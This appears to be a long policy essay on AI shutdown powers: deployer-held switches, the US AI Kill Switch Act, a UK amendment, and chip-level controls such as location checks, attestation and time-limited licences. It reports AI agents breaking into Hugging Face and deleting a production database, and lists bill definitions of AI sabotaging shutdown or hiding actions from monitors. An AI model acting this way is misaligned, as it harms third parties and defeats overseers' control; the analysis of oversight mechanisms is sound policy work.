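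Judges already take this kind of harm into account. They normally cancel a government decision they find unlawful, but the Northern District of California mentions a case where an appeals court left an environmental decision in force because cancelling it could have caused regional blackouts. A supplier that halts a model within seconds has no time to weigh such harm, unless someone has worked out beforehand which customers a sudden stop would endanger.

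Few hospitals could get the Pentagon's arrangement. A hospital could ask for a copy of the model to run on its own machines, but the developer would have to trust the hospital to guard the weights. The hospital would also have to test each new version itself, which is a lot to ask of an organisation that specialises in medicine. With an open-weight model, it would not need the developer's permission but would still have to do the testing.

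A slower stop would often be enough. The developer could give the hospital an hour's warning to call in staff before the model goes off, or the hospital could hold the switch and agree to use it when warned. These arrangements work well when the danger is to the hospital's own patients, because the hospital has to weigh their safety either way and its staff can see both risks. They work badly when the system is attacking someone else's computers, because an hour's delay means another hour of damage to people who never agreed to wait. The case for protecting a deployer from a sudden stop is therefore much weaker when the danger falls on outsiders.

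### A model that its developer cannot recall

A developer that cannot switch off a customer's model also cannot stop it when it finds a fault. Developers often discover faults after a model has gone into use, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. OpenAI could pause access because it controlled the servers. A developer whose model runs on a customer's sealed network can only send a warning and rely on the customer to act on it.

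The customer may have good reasons to delay. It relies on the model, may not consider the fault serious, and may not have a replacement ready. The Pentagon's tests for poisoned models add to the delay, because a repaired Claude is a new model and has to go through all of them again. Rushing the tests would put the repair into use sooner but make it easier for a new fault to get through.

The developer is also less likely to find the fault. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records, so it depends on officials to notice and report problems. If it learns through its commercial customers that Claude makes a certain kind of mistake, it will not know which military operations that mistake could affect.

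Distrust makes this worse. The Pentagon planned to spend up to six more months using a model from a company it called hostile. If Anthropic had found a serious fault in that time, it would have had to offer a new model, which was what the Pentagon said it feared. A customer in that position can keep a model with a known fault, accept a replacement from a supplier it does not trust, or switch off the system.

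A customer that wants a model its developer cannot switch off could therefore reasonably be asked to take on some of the developer's duties. It would watch for faults, report them, and repair or stop the model within a fixed time after a serious warning. A regulator could check whether a hospital or a bank had met that deadline, but very few people outside the Pentagon could check whether the department had met it on its classified networks.

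## The case for a government power to order a shutdown

A developer that controls its AI's off-switch decides whether there is an emergency. If the customer holds the switch, as the Pentagon does on its classified networks, the customer decides, and it also has reasons to keep the system running. Supporters of a government power want an official to be able to order a shutdown on behalf of people outside the contract, who may be hurt while the company and its customer wait. Legislators in the United States and Britain proposed such a power in 2026.

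Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the American bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), points out that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. OpenAI built its Control Room system voluntarily and could choose to let it decay.

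The better argument in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) is that governments will step in during an emergency anyway, so they should do it under rules written beforehand. In June the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu calls this improvising with a "blunt trade instrument" that had no defined thresholds and no options short of a shutdown. People who distrust the government have reason to agree with him, because an official acting under a specific law has to show that a listed event took place, and a court can check. The suppliers that cut off Windsurf and the Chinese-owned firms in 2025 offered them no similar protection.

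Lieu also compares the power to product recalls, which American regulators already order for contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison is apt on the question of who should decide, but it understates the damage a shutdown would do. A recalled car can often stay on the road until its owner takes it to a garage, whereas a shutdown takes a model away from all its users at once. Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making companies maintain a shutdown capability, but the poll result doesn't show support for letting officials order its use, which is the more contentious half of the bill.

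### Which companies the American bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes a hospital that only uses a model, but could cover a large software firm that sells a product built on someone else's model.

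These limits may not last. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Updates are reasonable because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models, but they also let the holder of the shutdown power change who is subject to it.

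Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. That is slow for an emergency law, given that OpenAI gives its staff only 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert.

### What has to happen before an order

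The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
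- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm. Lieu describes an AI agent that in April deleted a software company's entire production database. If the underlying model were expensive enough, officials could plausibly call that a loss of control, although it was far less serious than the catastrophes the sponsors have in mind.

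In another respect, the list is narrower than the sponsors suggest. Lieu writes that the government could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill requires that an incident has already occurred. If researchers found that a model's safeguards were easy to defeat but nobody had yet exploited the weakness, the secretary probably could not issue an order. The June export order was based on such a fear, and the sponsors' announcement presents the bill as a solution to it.

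The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill excludes testing and concerns systems offered to third parties. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which probably explains the mismatch. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by deliberate attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. It would have more trouble arguing that the bill covers an unreleased model. Congress would do better to cover internal systems explicitly, since a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released.

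### What officials could order

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The consultation could give the secretary intelligence that no developer has. It is a weak check, though, because neither official has to agree and the president appoints all three.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing the general rules for companies, the department must also consider graduated responses. The company might first slow the model down, limit access or computing power, or disable one capability, and suspend or shut down the whole system only if the danger called for it. Another option is to move the work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which a hospital, for example, would much prefer to losing its model.

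The department must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it has to consider this and graduated responses only when it writes the rules. The clause on emergency orders mentions neither, and it ties proportionality to the incident rather than to the harm a shutdown would do to customers. Lieu summarises the design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill permits that approach, but it doesn't require officials to try lesser measures or explain why they would fail.

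A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, so a shutdown should be reversible. The department must then verify that the company complied, and the secretary must report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report and no expiration date for an order.

Fines for defying an order can reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so defiance would be ruinous. One that earns more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, might find it cheaper to pay the fines, but the attorney general could still ask a court to make it comply.

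### The British proposal for data centres

The British proposal began with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, who worked with a campaign group on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already going through Parliament, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors, including two Conservatives. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and did not add the amendment. In August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) quotes him calling the power a "vital safety net".

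The revised clause, in the list of amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that give a minister the power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of, for example, large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

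This is a higher bar than the American rule on loss of control, which requires no harm. It is also more flexible, because the minister can act before anyone dies, on a reasonable belief about what will happen next. The clause has no revenue threshold, and it applies whether the AI system acted autonomously or a person directed it. Some compromise must still have happened, so a warning alone would not be enough.

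The British clause would require more preparation than the American bill. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure channels for receiving one, and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these requirements could mean up to two years in prison. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could resume work. That is sensible after a real emergency, but after a wrongful shutdown, customers would have to wait while the operator addressed a problem that may never have existed.

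Sobel's version put these duties only on data-centre operators. Clement-Jones extended them to the companies that provide AI systems, which should make it easier to stop one model without shutting down a data centre that unrelated customers also use. Both versions would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and to try to arrange a debate in each House. Customers who could not challenge the order would at least hear the government defend it in public.

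### Who may challenge an order

Under the American bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking does not pause the order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could be shut down for a week and never receive a reasoned reply. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

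It makes sense to keep the order in force during an appeal, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous system running by filing a petition. But the appeal then needs to be fast, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The same court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and declined to suspend the designation in the meantime. After six months without a model, many of its customers would have moved elsewhere or gone out of business, and a ruling that the order was unlawful would come too late for them.

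In Britain, the company could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The American bill provides no compensation. But the British clause attaches the right to apply to the court to the enforcement powers, which would let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves if they believed an operator was breaking the regulations. It gives no explicit right to apply to an operator that obeys the minister's original direction. The Lords version refers to the wrong subsection here, apparently because somebody inserted the prison terms without correcting the cross-references.

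| | American bill | British clause |
|---|---|---|
| Company that has to stop | Petition to the secretary, then review by the appeals court | High Court, if officials use the enforcement powers |
| Deployers and users at home | Notice from the company, where practicable | No notice and no right to apply |
| Deployers and users abroad | The same notice | No notice and no right to apply |

Deployers may have other ways to challenge a shutdown order. In England, anyone with a sufficient interest in a minister's decision, which could include a hospital, can ask a court to review it. An American deployer might sue under general administrative law, but a court could decide that Congress meant to exclude deployers when it gave the right of appeal only to the company.

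A customer can't count on the developer to appeal a shutdown order on its behalf. The developer may agree with the order, or it may want to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products. It may also lose much less than its customers do. The fees from one hospital would hardly justify months in court, and the developer may not know which patients are waiting.

That last problem also affects the secretary, who needs to know what would happen in hospitals and power stations before deciding whether to stop a model. The people who know best have no formal way to tell the secretary. Congress could let the operators of critical services ask for a slower stop or a temporary exemption while the order stayed in force for everyone else. It could also make each order expire after, say, two weeks unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons. An expiry date would also help foreign users,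 without giving thousands of them the right to sue.

### Political misuse

Critics fear that a president could use the power against a company he disliked, but the secretary would have to identify a covered incident, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and perhaps defend the decision in court. The conservative commentator Charles (2026) therefore overstates the danger when he warns, in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim".

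Still, these protections are weakest in the rule on loss of control, where an official looking for a pretext would look first. The rule sets no minimum harm, and advanced models do unintended things fairly often. Recent events add to the concern, since a shutdown order would have punished Anthropic for its public criticism far more heavily than the measures the California court found unlawful. The bill also exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it would make it harder for journalists and customers to find out whether an emergency was real.

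The sponsors can reply that the government already has a cruder power and used it in June. A law with defined incidents and a right of appeal would be an improvement if it replaced that power. As drafted, the bill would leave export law unchanged, so officials who couldn't show that an incident had occurred could still use an export order. The argument would be much stronger if Congress made the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model in an emergency.

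### Sudden stops and forged orders

A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, argues that authorities who don't know which services depend on a dangerous system may have to choose between letting it run and switching off equipment that many unrelated services need. Neither proposal requires anyone to map those dependencies. The British exercises would test whether an operator could receive and carry out an order, but not whether the hospitals and banks that use its services could cope with the shutdown. The American option of moving work to an earlier version is the most useful response to this problem, provided someone has kept that version ready and it doesn't have the same fault.

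A shutdown power also gives attackers a new target. The American bill limits this risk by leaving the technical switch with the company. A thief who stole the department's passwords could not turn off a model directly and would have to persuade the company's staff that a forged order was real. The bill doesn't explain how staff should verify an order, and the threat of a $20 million daily fine might discourage them from taking the time to do it. Britain's secure channels and exercises would help staff recognise a genuine order, although the channels would also need protection.

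### Models beyond the reach of an order

An order to a developer does not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The American bill could reach a big company that hosts such a model for paying customers, if the company earned enough from it, but not someone running a copy on a private server. When it updates the bill's definitions, the department would have to consider how developers release their weights. Lieu's answer is to prioritize closed models. In August he told CNBC that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That is a fair reason to start with closed models, but it will be weaker if open-weight models become capable of the same attacks.

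Britain's clause would apply to an open-weight model running in a British data centre, but not to a copy abroad. The government gave this as its reason for rejecting the idea in September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

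The government is right about the most extreme dangers, but the clause would still be useful for smaller ones. If an AI system running in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, stopping it there would help even if another copy existed in Texas. The attacker might move to a foreign server, but moving would take time, which the hospitals could use to repair their defences.

### Where the two proposals stand

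In late November the American bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, on 18 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the party will soon control the chamber.

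Lieu will also have to deal with a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations in those areas. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace weaker state ones, but he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further. One of the rival bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping the more protective state laws, which would bring the two sides closer.

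The British government opposes the shutdown clause, so it is unlikely to become law. On 19 October ministers proposed their own amendment instead. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse.

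Smith objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine the amendment. She also warns that regulation already delays Britain's access to foreign models, citing research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases there compared with the United States. A shutdown power might make them more reluctant. Sobel still wants such a power, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he is also pursuing separate legislation.

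## The case for remote controls built into AI chips

A shutdown order can't stop copies of a model on private servers or in hostile countries, but every copy needs chips, and only a few companies can make good ones. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want to build controls into the chips, so the controls still work after the chips change hands.

### Few makers and no recall

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the general argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but computing power depends on physical objects that officials can count and withhold. The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

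A government's influence over these companies largely ends when a chip is sold. An export control can block a shipment, but neither Nvidia nor the American government can recall a server that a distributor later resells. *The Chip Security Act*, a lobbying paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. The true number is very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) arrived at the same middle figure, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The smuggling itself is no longer in dispute. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on 3 December.

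Lawmakers mostly want chip controls to keep computing power from China, whereas many researchers also want a way to stop dangerous AI. To catch smugglers, a government needs to know where chips are, but to stop a dangerous system, it needs to be able to turn chips off, including those in its own country.

Supporters argue that controls would help honest buyers too. If the United States can't track its chips, it has to block sales to whole regions or put up with smuggling, and the Action Fund says tracking would allow more exports to trusted partners. In January 2024, RAND researchers likewise looked for controls that might justify exempting a chip from export restrictions. A Malaysian cloud company that couldn't otherwise buy the best chips might gladly accept a location check, and perhaps even a remote disable. Access to better chips is the best reason for a subject to agree to a control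 in its hardware, but it depends on the government relaxing its rules in return.

### Location verification

Location verification uses how quickly a chip answers a message to estimate where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

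No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 4 milliseconds. Light could travel 1,200 km in that time, and the signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most 600 km away. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so this chip is not in China.

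The delay gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server. A chip in the next building might take 20 milliseconds to reply over a slow network, so a late reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To make a distant chip look nearby, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a machine close to the server.

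Data travels through real networks more slowly than light in a vacuum, which makes the estimate less precise. The Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even the 50-mile figure requires a server fairly near the chip, because light covers 50 miles and back in about half a millisecond. This is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

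Under location verification as the Action Fund describes it, a chip would keep working normally wherever somebody took it, so the check is not an off-switch. A smuggler could evade it by disconnecting the chip from the internet or never installing the software. The check is therefore a way to identify chips that don't respond, so that they can be investigated.

### Attestation

Attestation lets an outsider check which chip a machine contains and what software it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and signs the fingerprint with its secret key. The outsider checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the fingerprint with the approved version's. If someone has altered the firmware even slightly, the fingerprints won't match. The Action Fund notes that Nvidia already markets this feature and big cloud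 providers use it to show customers that nobody has tampered with their work.

Today's attestation mainly covers a chip's identity and configuration. A chip could also fingerprint the program and model weights it loads, so that a regulator could check that a hospital was running the version the regulator had approved. But a fingerprint only shows that a program matches one somebody has already examined, so it would reveal little about a new program written by an attacker.

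A person with physical access to a server may also be able to fake the evidence. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from a server's main processor. With those keys, they could make an unprotected system look like a protected one. The attack is a greater concern with smugglers, who have time to take a server apart, than with cloud companies, which have reputations to lose.

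Attestation doesn't stop a chip either, but other people can base decisions on the result. A bank, for example, might refuse to send its data to a machine that fails the check. Attestation becomes part of an off-switch if the chip needs permission to run and whoever issues that permission gives it only to chips that pass.

### Time-limited licences

A time-limited licence is an off-switch. It is a short signed message that identifies a chip and sets how long, or for how much computing, the chip may run. The chip checks the signature and starts counting down. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops unless it has received another licence. It must also record which licences it has used, so that its owner can't load the same one again.

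CNAS made its licensing proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which pointed out that many chips already contained much of the necessary technology. The RAND researchers described a version they called offline licensing, in which the owner could load new licences without connecting the chip to the internet. They also described a control that would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, making it hard to combine thousands of chips to train a large model. Since the maker would set this limit before the sale, no outsider could later use it to stop the owner's work.

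Whoever holds the off-switch can stop a chip just by withholding its next licence, but the chip also stops if the issuer goes bankrupt, loses its signing key or suffers a long outage. A system that waits for a stop command would keep running in all of these cases. Licences therefore reduce missed stops but increase wrongful stops that nobody chose.

The length of each licence determines how quickly the issuer can shut chips down. Suppose licences last 90 days and renewal dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing them, half the chips will still be running after 45 days and the last will stop after 90. A hospital renting some of those chips would have weeks to find a replacement, but a dangerous system would also have weeks to do damage. One-minute licences would stop the dangerous system within a minute, but a two-minute fault at the issuer would also cut off every hospital using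 the chips.

Licences lasting 90 days would be good enough against smuggling, because a chip that will stop working within three months is worth much less to a smuggler, but shutting chips down in an emergency would require much shorter licences. A party subject to these controls could reasonably accept 90-day licences as part of an export deal and still refuse a licence that somebody could cancel within a minute. Some researchers would also require several parties to sign each licence, so that no government could withhold one on its own.

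### What engineers can build now

The three mechanisms are at very different stages. Location checks can run as a software update, and the Action Fund says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the tracking requirements in Congress's main bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff privately disagreed, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he told *MIT Technology Review* their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its actions since then support Foster's account.

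Licences are much harder to secure, because the chip's owner has physical access to it and may want to defeat them. This helps explain the low readiness rating from Barnett and colleagues. In 2025 Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed adding a separate processor to check what the chip is doing, and enclosing both in a casing that protects them from tampering. Manufacturers would have to build this into new chips.

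### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, with Foster as co-lead. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the original cosponsors included Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led the Senate version.

The first text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) went further than location checks. It would have made the Commerce Department study ways of checking a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then require any mechanism it considered appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* said this could allow slowed performance or a kill switch. That was a fair reading, because there is little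 reason to change how a smuggled chip works except to make it less useful.

The bill then became milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a later version to the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
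|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| How to comply | Location verification | Location checks, on-site audits, company certifications or other methods the department accepts |
| Additional mechanisms | The department must require those it considers appropriate | The department may require them |
| Disabling chips | Study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No such study by name, and a clause about kill switches |

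Under the clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Action Fund overstates this when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause means that Congress isn't ordering the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit the department from requiring one. The amendment still asks for a study of "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use that the department considers appropriate, and it doesn't change the department's other export powers.

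A company challenging a kill-switch requirement could argue that the clause shows what Congress intended, and a court might well agree. Congress could make its intent much clearer by writing that the department "may not require" such a mechanism under this or any other law. Supporters who say they oppose kill switches should not object to that wording.

The Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But the amendment lets the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and make companies supply the information. A government that wanted to cut off a particular foreign company could use this record to find out which chips the company had, though the record itself couldn't stop them from working.

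The alternatives to location checks help data centres that have no outside connection and so couldn't answer a remote server, but they may be easier to cheat. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The certifications depend on a company's word that it can account for its chips. The amendment calls these certifications "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed reports that a chip produces.

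The Act would do very little to restrain dangerous AI. It exempts chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't affect the data centres that American developers run there. A chip that fails a check abroad might have to be reported to the department, after its owner has had reasonable time to investigate or make repairs, but it would keep running in the meantime. Subjects have much less to fear from this than from a licence, since after a faulty check they would have to explain the failure but could carry on with their work.

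By July 2026 the Senate's defence bill was expected to include the Act and two other chip bills (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures, and Politico called his endorsement significant (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But as of 4 December Congress had not released the final text, so the wording on kill switches could still change.

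### Nvidia's own rule, and what may follow it

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software records each chip's identity and location, and those records are used in Commerce Department audits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays.

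Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is strong evidence that location checks work at scale when customers cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that the checks work on smugglers, who don't want to cooperate. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), though an honest cloud company gives up some privacy by using it. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

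Neither the rule nor the Act as drafted would switch off a chip. Verification makes a remote disable easier to build, though not inevitable, because it provides much of what a licensing system needs: an identity for each chip, a secret key to prove it, and regular contact with an outside server. The main missing part is a mechanism that stops the chip from running without permission. Adding this securely would be a serious engineering job, and the owner of an existing chip could decline to install the update.

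The Act has moved away from disabling chips since 2025, and its supporters now campaign on the promise that it contains no kill switch. But verification will also produce lists of missing chips that are still working in China, and lawmakers who see those lists may want to act against the chips. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he already plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

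Foster's proposal would go much further than the Act he is sponsoring now. Under that Act, a Malaysian cloud company whose chips failed a check because of a broken network cable would have time to repair the cable and explain the failure. If its chips needed a licence to connect, the same fault could take its customers offline. A company that accepts location checks today can reasonably ask for a legal guarantee that failing one will never stop its chips automatically.

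## The case against any remote switch in a chip

Nvidia has argued since August 2025 that nobody should be able to turn a chip off remotely, though it now makes some foreign customers report where their chips are. It published the argument in English and Chinese, days after a Chinese regulator questioned whether its chips already had such a function. Nvidia had sales to protect, so its argument needs checking against what has happened to other systems with built-in access for outsiders.

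### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to kill switches mainly on technical grounds. The post was written by David Reber, the company's chief security officer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber argues that a secure system has several layers of protection, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. But whoever controls a kill switch can stop the chip however good the other layers are. He calls a hardwired switch a "permanent flaw" and says the law should require companies to fix weaknesses, not create them.

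A shared weakness is worse than many separate ones. Suppose 1,000 data centres each have an independent 1% chance of breaking down each year. About ten will break down in a typical year, and their customers can move to the other 990. Now suppose all 1,000 depend on one control that has a 1% chance of failing each year. The average is still ten breakdowns a year, but all 1,000 data centres break down together, about once in a hundred years, and their customers have nowhere to go.

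Reber also objects that a switch would work without the owner's consent. He accepts features such as remote wiping for lost phones because the user chooses them. He argues that a kill switch is more like a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car he has sold. The comparison captures how an honest owner would feel, but it leaves out third parties. A switch that needed the owner's consent could not stop an owner who was using the chips to attack someone.

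Nvidia has since relaxed its own standard of consent. In December 2025 it launched location software that let customers track their own chips, and it repeated that there was no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). A year later it made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. A company that must accept tracking to get the chips it needs has given only weak consent.

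Finally, Reber warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and so harm America's economy and security. Buyers would look for another supplier if they feared a switch. Nvidia's experience in China is the obvious but messy test of this prediction.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

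The regulator offered very little evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". But lawmakers would be unlikely to demand a feature that the chips already had, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) went further than the translation, reporting that the regulator had said these technologies were built into the H20. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, doubted the claim because the announcement lacked detail. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to control them.

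The worry about future chips was more reasonable. Bill Foster, the congressman who now plans a licensing bill, had already told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting. A Chinese company could believe Nvidia about the H20 and still fear that Congress would require a switch in a later chip.

Chinese authorities then told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on 12 August. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Nvidia had sold none there by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July an American official still described the quantity exported as "very small", according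 to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

China began admitting limited numbers of H200s that summer, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

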